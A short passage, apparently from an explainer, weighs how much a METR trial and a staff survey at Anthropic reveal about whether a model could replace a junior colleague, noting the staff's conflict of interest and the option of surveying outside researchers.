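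The trial provides much less evidence about whether staff can tell that a model could replace a junior colleague, because METR did not ask the programmers that question. If Anthropic's staff overestimate AI in the same way, their "no" is somewhat more convincing, because they thought the model fell short despite tending to exaggerate its usefulness. However, they work for the company that would have to meet stricter requirements if they said yes. A survey of outside researchers with the same access to the model would remove that conflict of interest, but it would still collect opinions about the model's ability without testing it.
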